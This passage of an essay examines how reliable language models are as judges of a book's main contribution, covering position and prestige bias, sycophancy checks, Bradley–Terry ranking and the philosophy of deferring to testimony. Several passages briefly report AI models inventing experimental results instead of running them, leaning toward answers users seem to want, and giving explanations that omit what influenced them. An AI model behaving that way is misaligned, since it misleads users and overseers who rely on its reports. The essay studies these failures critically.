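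Style may not be the whole explanation. To save time, the models had predicted the results of their experiments instead of running them, and invented results can be tidier than real ones. The fifteen pairs were also chosen for their extreme scores, so they are a poor guide to the rest. A second experiment gives better evidence about style. Li and colleagues had a model reword human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. Once it had reworded 40% of the text, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that gain may have been deserved, because the writing may have become clearer.

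The model-written papers in this simulation were shorter than the human ones, so the preference for length is not universal. A user who marks down longer descriptions to correct for this preference might make the ranking worse. Making the descriptions equally long avoids the problem.

The simulated referees also tended to give human-written papers lower scores when the abstracts contained more negative words, such as those used in papers on risk and bias. This is only a correlation within 100 papers, but it matters for a book that mainly corrects a mistake. The user can describe the book's contribution once as showing that earlier historians misread the tax records and once as giving the first correct reading of them. If the book wins only with the second description, the model is responding to the tone.

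### The order of the candidates

A model that attends only to content should name the same winner whether natural selection or common descent comes first, but many models don't. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small models compare pairs of answers in both orders, and their verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3%, 44.4% and 76.2% of the pairs. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight models compare chatbot answers containing advertisements and found an average inconsistency rate of 31.4%, with 24.4% for the most consistent model. The rate can be higher still for long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of the pairs in one collection.

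*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says the effect is strongest when two candidates are close in quality, so the rates partly reflect how hard the comparisons were. A reversal between natural selection and common descent may therefore mean that the model rates them about equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends recording a reversal as a tie.

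Models also differ in which position they favour and how strongly, so a user can't assume that one model's bias applies to another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in 908 comparisons. The model consistently chose whatever came second in 794 of them and whatever came first in only one. The order affected DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdict in 142 comparisons, of which 68 favoured the second position and 38 the first.

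The wording of the question can have a similar effect. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an experiment in which words such as "more" and "less" in logically equivalent maths questions pushed models towards the answer containing the same word. A reader can test for this by sometimes also asking which of two contributions is less important, and checking that the model picks the one it didn't choose as more important.

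### Repeating the question and changing the standard

It is best to start a new conversation for each repetition, as Lu and colleagues did, because within one conversation the model's input includes its previous answer, which it may just repeat. Pataranutaporn and colleagues averaged over hundreds of papers, so chance variations largely cancelled out, and they suggest that one rating per paper would be enough. Someone asking about one book can only average over repeated answers. This reduces random variation but not bias, so a model that favours longer descriptions will favour them however many times the user asks.

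The user can check whether the model is applying her standard by changing it. If she asks which contribution did most to organise later research, common descent should do better than it did on explanatory power. If she asks what persuaded naturalists at the time, the assembled evidence should do better. A model that chooses natural selection every time is probably repeating the usual opinion of the book. But some changes should not affect the answer. Common descent is the strongest candidate both for organising research and for changing how people saw themselves, so switching between those two standards should give the same answer, as should rewording either one. The user should write down what she expects before she asks, because almost any pattern of answers can seem reasonable afterwards.

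### Hiding the author's name

In a second experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues put different authors' names and institutions on 330 papers and had four models rate each version on a six-point scale. GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the names of leading male economists than under no name. The gap between its ratings of papers from the top quarter of the journals and those from the third quarter was smaller. Random names made no detectable difference. Every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured famous names, and all four favoured papers attributed to MIT or Harvard.

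Human referees also respond to famous names, perhaps more strongly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Huber and others invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. When the reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 65.4% when they saw only the colleague's. The two experiments differ too much to compare their effects directly.

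Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested newer models on a task closer to choosing what to read. Eight models each recommended one of ten computer-science papers in answer to a research question. The models saw each paper's title and abstract, along with its authors' citation records, their institutions and the place of publication. When the researchers swapped the author and publication details between prestigious and obscure papers, 39.2% of the recommendations changed. For GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was 22% to 27%.

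Some of those recommendations would have changed anyway, because the models answer partly at random and the researchers asked each question only once per version. But randomness alone can't explain why the most prestigious papers' share of the recommendations fell from 52.1% with their own details to 32.5% with the details of obscure papers.

In a preliminary test on three small models, Jinadu and colleagues found that the place of publication had the most influence and the authors' institution almost none. However, *Prestige over Merit* (2025) found that identical papers were more likely to be rejected when they named a less prestigious institution. Since it isn't clear which cue a given model will follow, a user should remove the publisher, the series, the acknowledgements and any endorsements as well as the author's name. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is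 revealed*, a press release about related research, recommends running the comparison on both versions.

Telling the model to ignore prestige is a weaker remedy. In Jinadu and colleagues' experiment, the firmest instruction reduced the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder instruction made the three commercial models, as a group, slightly more susceptible to prestige. The firmest instruction reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more, from 31.6% to 7.6%. So a model may stop mentioning an author's reputation while still being influenced by it.

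This check doesn't really work on the *Origin*, because a model will recognise the book from almost any page. The name also matters less when all the candidates come from one book, but a great deal when a user compares two books or asks whether the salt-tax monograph is any good.

### Objections, passages and human readers

To test for sycophancy, the user can object in the same conversation, with something like "I don't think that's right", and see whether the model keeps its verdict. She should repeat this in several conversations, because a model may give in only some of the time. Afterwards she can offer a real argument, such as that Wallace would have published natural selection anyway. A good judge would at least take that into account.

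Asking the model for a passage lets the user check its claims about the book, but doesn't reveal what led to its verdict, since a model's explanation can leave out what influenced it. For natural selection, the model might cite Darwin's discussion of how an organ as complex as the eye could have developed by small steps. The user has to read the passage to check that it matches the model's description. The passage does support the view that natural selection explains apparent design, but it can't show that nobody had explained this before, or that explaining it matters more than establishing common descent. The user needs other books to check the first claim and an argument to assess the second.

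The user should compare the model's answer with those of at least two human readers, because when a single reader disagrees with the model, either could be wrong. With two, the user can see how much qualified people differ on the question. Each reader should name a contribution before seeing the list of candidates, in case the list omits the best one, and should choose before seeing the model's answer or the other reader's. If the two readers choose differently, the model's disagreement with one of them is no evidence against it. If they agree and the model differs, the user should look at their reasons before deciding which answer is wrong.

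### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the user settles on four candidates: natural selection, common descent, the assembled evidence, and the idea that differences between individuals are the raw material of change. The standard is whether a candidate explains something nobody had explained before. All the results below are invented.

Four candidates make six pairs. Asking about each pair five times in each order gives 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 answers. She matches each answer with one about the same pair in the opposite order, which gives 30 matches. In nine of these the winner changes with the order, so the reversal rate is 9/30, or 30%. If each answer had been a coin toss, the expected rate would have been 50%, and a rate of 30% or less would have come up about 2% of the time.

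Reversals can come from a preference for one position or from randomness. In eight of the nine reversals, the model chose whichever candidate came second. If randomness were the only cause, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this model probably favours the second position. Asking in both orders stops the preference from helping any one candidate, but it makes the candidates look closer together.

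The table counts every answer, so a reversal gives each candidate in the pair one win. The total in each row is the sum of that candidate's wins against its three opponents.

| Candidate | Wins against natural selection | Against common descent | Against the evidence | Against individual variation | Total wins | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | – | 6 | 9 | 9 | 24 | 12.3 |
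| Common descent | 4 | – | 7 | 9 | 20 | 7.1 |
| Assembled evidence | 1 | 3 | – | 7 | 11 | 2.3 |
| Individual variation | 1 | 1 | 3 | – | 5 | 1.0 |

The strengths come from the Bradley–Terry model, which *DIAL* (2026) traces to a paper that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each candidate i a positive number s_i, and assumes that the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

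A candidate with three times another's strength should win three out of four comparisons between them. Only the ratios of strengths matter, so the user can set the weakest candidate's strength to 1.

The best-fitting strengths are those for which every candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. To find them, she starts by giving every candidate a strength of 1 and then repeatedly applies the rule

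new s_i = W_i / Σ_j [ n_ij / (s_i + s_j) ]

where W_i is the candidate's total wins and n_ij is the number of times i met j, here always 10. In the first round each sum is 3 × 10/2 = 15, so natural selection's strength becomes 24/15 = 1.6 and common descent's 20/15 = 1.33. The other two become 0.73 and 0.33. She puts these numbers back into the rule until they stop changing, and then divides them all by the smallest. To check natural selection's strength, she can add up its expected wins:

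10 × (12.3/19.4 + 12.3/14.6 + 12.3/13.3) = 6.34 + 8.42 + 9.25 = 24.01

This matches its 24 actual wins, apart from rounding.

According to these strengths, natural selection has a 63% chance of beating common descent and a 92% chance of beating individual variation. The first result is uncertain, because even if all 60 answers were independent, the 95% range for the ratio of the top two strengths would run from about 0.6 to 4.9, and a ratio below 1 would put common descent first. The user can conclude that this model tends to rank natural selection and common descent above the other two ideas by this standard, but not that it reliably ranks one of the two above the other.

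A strength of 12.3 also describes how reliably natural selection beats individual variation, not that it is twelve times as important. A judge with perfect eyesight would always pick the taller of two people, even if they differed by a millimetre. A candidate that won every comparison would have no finite strength. The model also assumes that the candidates lie on a single scale. If a judge's preferences formed a cycle, the calculation would still produce strengths, and the user would notice the cycle only by looking at the individual pairs.

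More answers would narrow the range for this model, but they would still come from one model with one training history. They also would not show that explanatory power was the right standard. Suppose the user now asks which contribution did most to organise later research, and the model picks common descent over natural selection in eight answers out of ten. She should expect this change if the model is applying the standard, but she still has to decide which standard her students need.

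### A book that nobody has reviewed

The user should check that the model has no received opinion of the salt-tax monograph to repeat. Before supplying the text, she can turn off web search, give the title and author, and ask the model about the book and its reviews. Lu and colleagues used a similar probe when they asked GPT-4o whether each finance paper had been published. An answer of "I don't know" doesn't prove that the model has no opinion to repeat, since it may have learned something that it fails to recall when asked directly. A correct description of the argument would be a clear warning that the model was trained on material about it, perhaps because the author had already published the chapters as articles.

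The author's own opinion is now the main one the model might repeat. To test for this, the user can run the comparisons twice, once with the complete book and once without the introduction, the conclusion and the publisher's description. Suppose the model ranks the thesis about royal finance above the tables of household salt purchases in eight answers out of ten with the complete book, but in only three without those parts. The model was then probably following the author's account of her own book. But the shorter version may also have left out arguments that the thesis needs, so the user should read the removed pages before ranking the tables higher.

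Two of the checks work better for an unknown scholar than they did for Darwin. The model is unlikely to recognise her prose, so hiding her name also hides her identity. And if the model's answer is just as detailed without the text as with it, the model must be making things up.

Other checks become harder. Nobody has published a list of the book's contributions, so a missing one is easy to overlook. The user can ask the model to go through the book chapter by chapter and name one possible contribution from each, which also helps the middle chapters get as much consideration as the ending. Novelty is even harder to check, because nothing in the monograph can prove that its tables are new. If the model calls them the first of their kind, the user should ask it for the closest earlier work and look that work up. If the model can't name any, it may only be repeating the author's claim to be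 first.

Finding two people to compare with the model also takes more effort for the monograph than for the *Origin*. The user can read what many historians have written about the *Origin*, but the model has probably learned from them too. She may have to ask two specialists to read the whole monograph. Their answers would be independent of anything the model had read, so their agreement with it would be much better evidence than the historians' agreement about Darwin. If the verdict will affect the author's career and the user has time for only one of the ten steps, she should ask the specialists.

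## When a reader may adopt the verdict as their own

Suppose a student who has never read the *Origin* asks a model which of the book's contributions best explained something nobody had explained before. The model picks natural selection, the answer passes her checks, and two biology lecturers agree with it. She can write that a language model ranks natural selection first, but it is less clear whether she may write "natural selection is the book's most important contribution" as her own view. If she does so without seeing the reasons for herself, she is deferring, which means adopting a judgement because someone else made it.

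People often defer on matters of fact. A doctor relies on chemists and engineers whose work she could not check, and nobody minds. But many people are uneasy about deferring on values. In an example from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. A reliable friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without thinking any further. Few people would have minded if she had taken her friend's word on a factual question, such as whether animals can suffer.

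One explanation is that there is no moral or aesthetic knowledge for the friend to pass on. But Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, and Hopkins (2011), in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, point out that Eleanor would then gain nothing by thinking for herself either. Appealing to disagreement has the same weakness, because if disagreement among critics shows that they are unreliable, it also gives me a reason to doubt my own opinion. A good objection to deference has to explain why Eleanor should prefer her own thinking to the word of someone who is at least as likely to be right.

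### Experience of the work

Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, from the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*, is that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". He thought people could pass them on only within very narrow limits. Taken literally, the principle is too strict, since a good photograph can show a good deal about a painting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) describes attempts to repair it, such as Errol Lord's suggestion that we need acquaintance with the particular aesthetic quality and can get it from a reproduction.

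The principle rules out relying on a human critic's word just as it rules out relying on a model's. It would stop our student from declaring the *Origin* beautifully written, whoever told her so. It has much less force against her claim about natural selection, because explanatory power doesn't depend on how the book strikes a reader. A geneticist who has never read Darwin can know what natural selection explains and that earlier naturalists had no good account of it. Whether the phone bill in the widow's memoir is convincing is much closer to the kind of judgement Wollheim had in mind.

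Hopkins distinguishes two reasons why someone might reject aesthetic testimony. Either it can't supply aesthetic knowledge, or it can but we ought not to use it. He finds the second more promising. If a friend has been right about a hundred films, you have good grounds to believe her about the next one, yet many people still feel that you shouldn't call it excellent until you have seen it.

Hopkins points out that experts regularly turn down knowledge. A historian may consider a colleague's judgement as good as her own, or better, and still refuse to adopt his conclusion until she has worked through his argument. Hopkins suggests two rules that might govern aesthetic beliefs in a similar way. One is Wollheim's principle. The other is that you have a right to an aesthetic belief only if you grasp what makes it true. To believe that a pot is beautiful, you would have to see how its shape and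 colour make it so. Hopkins endorses neither rule. Our student could satisfy the second more easily, since she might grasp why natural selection explains so much without reading the *Origin*.

Hopkins also discusses two accounts of testimony. On one, listeners have a default right to believe what people tell them, and they gain knowledge if the speaker has it. If a model knows nothing, as some critics hold, the student can't gain knowledge from it this way, though she could from a friend who knows. On the other account, which Hopkins calls Humean, she reasons from the source's past record to the truth of its present claim, much as she might trust a thermometer. She can reason this way about a model as well as a friend, but only if the source has a record.

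It is hard to establish a track record in judging values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Wallbank that a critic who often agrees with you may only share your taste. The student has the same difficulty with a model, and she should not give it the default trust she would give a friend.

### Grasping the reasons

Hills thinks Eleanor lacks understanding. On her account, to understand why a moral claim is true, you must be able to follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in your own words. You must also be able to infer the claim from the reasons for it, supply the reasons when given the claim, and do both in similar cases. Testimony can give you a true belief in a moment, but it doesn't usually give you these abilities, which take practice.

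The same test works for Darwin. The student can probably repeat that natural selection explains, without a designer, why eyes and wings suit their uses. To check whether she understands the ranking, a teacher could tell her that Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, described a version of natural selection in an appendix to a book on naval timber in 1831, and ask whether that weakens the case for putting natural selection first. She would have to decide whether an explanation that almost nobody noticed counts as an earlier explanation and, if so, what that would mean for common descent. If she can only go back and ask the model, she is still relying on its judgement.

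Hills objects to what she calls pure testimony, a bare claim without reasons. Models usually give reasons, and a user can ask for more. Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate. This suggests that a long exchange with a model might help the student understand more than a single answer would. She still has to exercise the abilities that understanding requires herself. Reading a fluent explanation can make her feel able to give one even when she can't. The same thing can happen with a textbook, when a student follows the chapter but can't answer the questions at the end.

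Hills values understanding partly because it is part of good character. Kant described two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and one out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who gives correct change because somebody told him it was right. She says he does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. This part of her argument applies fully to someone who asks a model whether to report a colleague, but hardly at all to a ranking of Darwin's ideas, because accepting a biologist's word on that doesn't make anyone less virtuous.

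Hills also accepts that deferring is sometimes best. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. He should probably believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) goes much further and argues that there is no general problem with moral testimony. In one example, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer than Sara's, for more money. Because they have an interest in the answer, they ask a friend and accept what she says. This seems sensible. Sliwa thinks further reflection might even make things worse, because the couple could talk themselves out of good advice. People also differ in how well they recognise unfairness or rudeness, just as doctors differ in how well they read X-rays,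 so it makes sense to rely on those who do it better.

Sliwa explains our unease about other cases differently. A man who has to phone a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know. Someone who always asks her mother what to do, so that she can blame her afterwards, has the wrong motive. Eleanor's mistake is to rely on one friend about a controversial question, since another equally sensible friend would have told her the opposite. The owner of a disputed Monet would make the same mistake about a matter of fact if he believed the first expert he consulted on whether the painting was authentic.

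Sliwa's explanation of Eleanor's case seems to me the most useful for readers of AI verdicts. "What is the most important contribution of the *Origin*?" is controversial while the standard is open, so the student shouldn't settle it on one source's word, human or machine. Once she has fixed the standard, informed people disagree less and deference becomes more reasonable. Asking several models is a poor way to find out how controversial a question is, because models tend to resemble one another more than people do. Tom and Sara also have a reason to prefer a friend's verdict to a model's. A model has no stake in who pays for the wedding, but it may lean towards the answer they seem to want, which would reproduce the bias they were trying to escape.

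In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa replies that Hills's list of the abilities that make up understanding is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. If that is right, a model's explanations might enable a student to pass all of Hills's tests about grief without understanding it as a widow does.

### The value of working it out

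A person could see the work, grasp the reasons and still be missing something. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen imagines Brandon, who tours museums with an audio guide. Brandon looks only at the paintings and details the guide mentions, and he accepts its judgement only when he can see the quality for himself. He meets Wollheim's demand for acquaintance, and we would have little reason to reject any of his opinions, but his engagement with art seems impoverished because he never looks for anything on his own.

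Nguyen explains this by comparing art appreciation to playing a game. Players try to win, but often play for the sake of trying. Similarly, we try to judge a film correctly because the effort makes us look more closely, change our interpretation and argue with our friends. Someone who settles a dispute about the anime film *Paprika* by announcing that 83% of critics liked it has ended the activity that made the question worth asking. In science we mostly want the right answer, so good reasons for trusting the expert are enough.

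Brandon's case raises a problem for anyone who checks a model's verdict by reading the passage it cites. If our student reads Darwin's pages on the eye because the model cited them, and stops once she sees that they match its description, she has done what Brandon does. The check is still worthwhile because it can expose an error, but it doesn't show her what she would have noticed without being told where to look. To find that out, she could read a chapter and choose her own candidate before asking for the model's answer.

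Human experts write the audio guide, so Nguyen's objection isn't to machines either. But a model makes the temptation arise more often, because it can produce a guide in a minute, even for an unreviewed monograph on salt taxes.

Philosophers have questioned whether we care more about the process of forming aesthetic beliefs than about ending up with good ones. Nguyen's account also depends on why a person is asking. An education board deciding what fifteen-year-olds should learn about evolution wants the best answer, and would be foolish to accept a worse one because the search for it was more enjoyable. In the later *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), Nguyen describes the avoidance of aesthetic testimony as a social norm that people have adopted, much as players adopt the rules of a game. On that view, a borrowed judgement is still usable, and people can set the rule aside when they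 are doing something else.

Taste can also begin with borrowing. In *Why We Like Things*, the writer Celine Nguyen (2026) recalls that at 22 she met a woman who always knew which albums and restaurants to choose, and that she later fell in love with her and wanted to be her. It took Nguyen some years to see that there was an art to choosing. Brandon's mistake is that he never stops relying on the audio guide.

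### Choosing a book and claiming an opinion

Sometimes a reader only needs a verdict to be correct. Hopkins considers a person who picks a film on a friend's recommendation. She can't see every film to find the best one, and if she forms no view, she has to choose at random. Hopkins argues that the rule against using testimony no longer applies in that situation. The historian with forty papers on salt taxes is in the same position. If a model's ranking is reliable enough, she can follow it without understanding it.

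Hopkins adds that once you have seen the film, your friend's opinion should count for nothing, and that if you still can't decide whether it was good, you should stay undecided. That seems right for judging whether the *Origin* is gracefully written, but too strict for judging explanatory power. If our student reads the whole book and can't decide between natural selection and common descent, the considered view of two biologists is still evidence, and she doesn't have to ignore it to respect her own judgement.

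A review is different because readers assume it reports the reviewer's own reading. Similarly, if I say that a film is great, you will assume that I have seen it unless I add "according to a friend". *Norms of Belief and Norms of Assertion in Aesthetics*, by Jon Robson, asks whether such cases show anything about what we may believe, or only about what we may assert. Either way, a reviewer misleads her readers if she prints a model's verdict on the salt-tax monograph under her name as the result of her own reading, even if she may be entitled to believe it. She can avoid this by saying where the verdict came from, though her editor may then question whether to pay her for it.

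A student is entitled to ask why she received a grade, so a teacher who adopts a model's mark needs at least the abilities on Hills's list, including the ability to say what would have earned a higher mark. He doesn't need to have found every fault himself. In a seminar, even a perfect explanation may not be enough, because the point is for students to learn to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lord and Madeleine Ransom worry that deference stunts taste, much as giving a child a calculator stops her from learning arithmetic. A student who defends the model's ranking well still hasn't practised making one herself.

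### How people respond to AI verdicts

These distinctions assume that readers can tell a good verdict from one that merely sounds good. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 ethical dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the 900 raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier part of the study, people slightly preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants.

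The Decoder took this to mean that AI can match or surpass human moral reasoning. That goes further than the study, which measured how good the advice seemed to people recruited online and has the word "perceived" in its title. When the study was still a preprint, Scientific American reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such results because the column's questions are so difficult. If the questions are hard enough to need an ethicist, a rater may not be able to tell which answer is better.

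Style may account for some of the preference. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about a different experiment, in which people compared ten pairs of moral answers by undergraduates and GPT-4. The explanation may not apply to Appiah, who writes far better than most undergraduates. Whether advice is labelled as human or AI also matters. Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones when the advice was identical.

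In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether people adopt a chatbot's advice, rather than how highly they rate it. They showed 767 Americans an argument by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The participants' judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them. Since ChatGPT had argued both sides, its advice could hardly have been reliable in both cases.

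People also adopt answers that are wrong. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is incorrect, and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant got them right. In the first of three experiments, people with access to an accurate assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people working alone, and those with an inaccurate one scored about 15 points lower. Using the assistant raised people's confidence even when its answers were wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Nobody can give a reader that kind of feedback on a verdict about Darwin's most important contribution, so a mistaken one may last much longer.

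The best evidence that relying on AI weakens people's own judgement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced a system for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else that changed in the meantime may explain the drop. Spotting a growth is also a characterising judgement with a fairly clear standard, and an experienced reader of history might lose the ability to recognise a good argument more slowly or more quickly. No comparable study has followed reviewers or examiners.

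Because the models' choices are already so alike, whether users end up with the same opinions depends largely on how far they follow the models. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 participants to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with and without an AI model's suggestions. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. Both experiments were short, and neither shows that a whole population's opinions have converged.

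Even a reliable model could do harm if experts defer to it. Nguyen cites Finnur Dellsén's argument that outsiders can trust a consensus of experts only if the experts reasoned independently. A single historian who defers to a good model may improve her own chance of being right about the salt-tax monograph. But if every historian of taxation does so, an outsider learns no more from their agreement than from the model's answer. For the same reason, a user who consults two specialists to check a model's verdict should ask each whether they have already put the question to a model.

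## Who answers for the verdict

Suppose a newspaper critic asks a model about the salt-tax monograph and prints its verdict that the thesis about royal finance is the book's main contribution. The author writes in to complain that the review ignores her tables of household purchases, which took her nine years to compile. The model produced the verdict, a developer trained the model, the critic printed the verdict and an editor approved it. Each of them is responsible in some sense, but it isn't obvious who owes the author a reply.

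### Four senses of responsibility

Being responsible for a verdict can mean having caused it, being answerable for its reasons, being open to blame or credit for it, or being legally liable for it. An AI system can cause a verdict, but that alone doesn't make it answerable for the reasons, just as a faulty thermometer can cause a wrong diagnosis without being answerable for it.

The philosopher David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory of moral responsibility needs all three notions in his title. He developed them in a later book, which Talbert (2016) reviews in *Responsibility from the Margins*. Attributability concerns what an action reveals about someone's character, and we respond to it with admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of a person's judgement, and we respond with approval or disapproval.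 Accountability concerns the regard people show for others, and we respond with gratitude or anger. Each requires a different capacity, so a person can be responsible in one way and not in another. Shoemaker thinks a psychopath's cruelty deserves disdain but that anger is inappropriate, because an angry person demands that the wrongdoer acknowledge what he has done to someone, and the psychopath can't.

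Attributability and accountability are two ways of being open to blame or credit. A critic who pans a book out of spite shows a bad character, which is a matter of attributability, and slights the author, which is a matter of accountability. A model would need settled cares or commitments to have a character in this sense, and the mixed evidence about models' preferences leaves it in doubt whether they have any. Accountability looks even harder for a model to meet. It can write the author an apology, but the words alone don't show that it appreciates what nine years of work meant to her.

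Talbert doubts that blame always requires so much. People stay angry with the dead, and with committed Mafiosi whom they don't expect to persuade. He suggests that one kind of anger is simply a response to unjustifiable cruelty by another intelligent being. Even if he is right, the author could be angry with the model in this way only if something in it amounted to cruelty or contempt.

The law is clearer about who is responsible. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A legislature could make an AI model a legal person, as companies already are. But unlike a company, a model owns nothing, so any damages would have to come from whoever funded it.

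### Stating reasons and being held to them

Answerability may look like the easiest of the moral senses of responsibility for a model to satisfy. In Shoemaker's account, an answerable person can say why she did one thing rather than another, which means she can recognise the reasons for the alternative. When asked why it chose natural selection over common descent, a model will set out the case for each and explain its preference, often better than a human critic would.

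But stating reasons is easier than being held to them. If a critic writes that new evidence matters more than a new thesis, having said the opposite last month, readers can point this out, and she has to reconcile the two reviews or withdraw one. A model that gives this reason to one user is not bound by it when the next user asks about another book. Its stated reasons may also leave out what influenced the verdict.

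The difference grows with time. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* argues that when we hold someone answerable, we have to consider their capacities now as well as at the time of the act, and be ready to listen to their answer. By the time the author's letter arrives, the developer may have withdrawn the model that read her book. Its successor could defend or criticise the verdict, but it would be commenting on a different system's output.

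A developer could reduce the problem by giving a system a permanent record of its verdicts and a procedure for comparing new verdicts with old ones and publishing corrections. This would serve much the same purpose as a newspaper's corrections column, and authors might well prefer it to a critic who never replies to letters. Still, someone would have to decide which complaints were justified, and no one could tell from the record whether the system kept to its reasons because it accepted them or only because its operator had told it to be consistent.

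### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. For an ordinary product, the instructions determine whether the user or the manufacturer has control. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

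A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines and traditional ideas of responsibility could not cover them.

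Another of Matthias's examples is closer to a verdict on a book. A program looks for cancer cells in lung samples and sometimes reports cancer in healthy people. He rejects the solution of having an expert confirm each diagnosis because the program is meant for places that have no expert. The critic, however, can read the monograph herself. Although she couldn't have predicted the model's verdict, she could have declined to print it. A gap is more likely where nobody looks at the verdict before it takes effect, as when an online bookshop uses a model to rank thousands of new titles and the monograph ends up on page 90.

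Some philosophers reply that AI makes too many people responsible rather than too few. The developer may have known about a fault, a manager may have bought the system without testing it, and a user may have trusted it too readily. This seems right about the critic's case, where the practical danger is that everyone blames someone else. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further, arguing that our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include new technologies. That is easier to accept for correction than for blame. The developer can change a model that gives a bad verdict, but calling this "holding the model responsible" adds little unless the model understands the complaint.

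Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks why a responsibility gap would matter if there were one. Matthias himself notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Compensation may be enough for the executive, but it would do less for the author, who wants to know why her tables came second. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, lists apologies and explanations among the things people may struggle to get when no one is accountable.

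Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps and think Matthias described only one of them, the lack of anyone to blame. The other three arise when people can't explain what they did with a system's help, when public bodies can't account to citizens for their decisions, and when those who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job. The distinction is useful in the critic's case. She can easily be blamed for the ranking she printed, but if she can't explain it, the author still has no answer.

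### Blame for the nearest person

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex automated system fails, people may blame the nearest human for something she barely controlled, and this protects the system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were supplying water to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the tank, so the operators had to infer it from another reading, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

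Elish's more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

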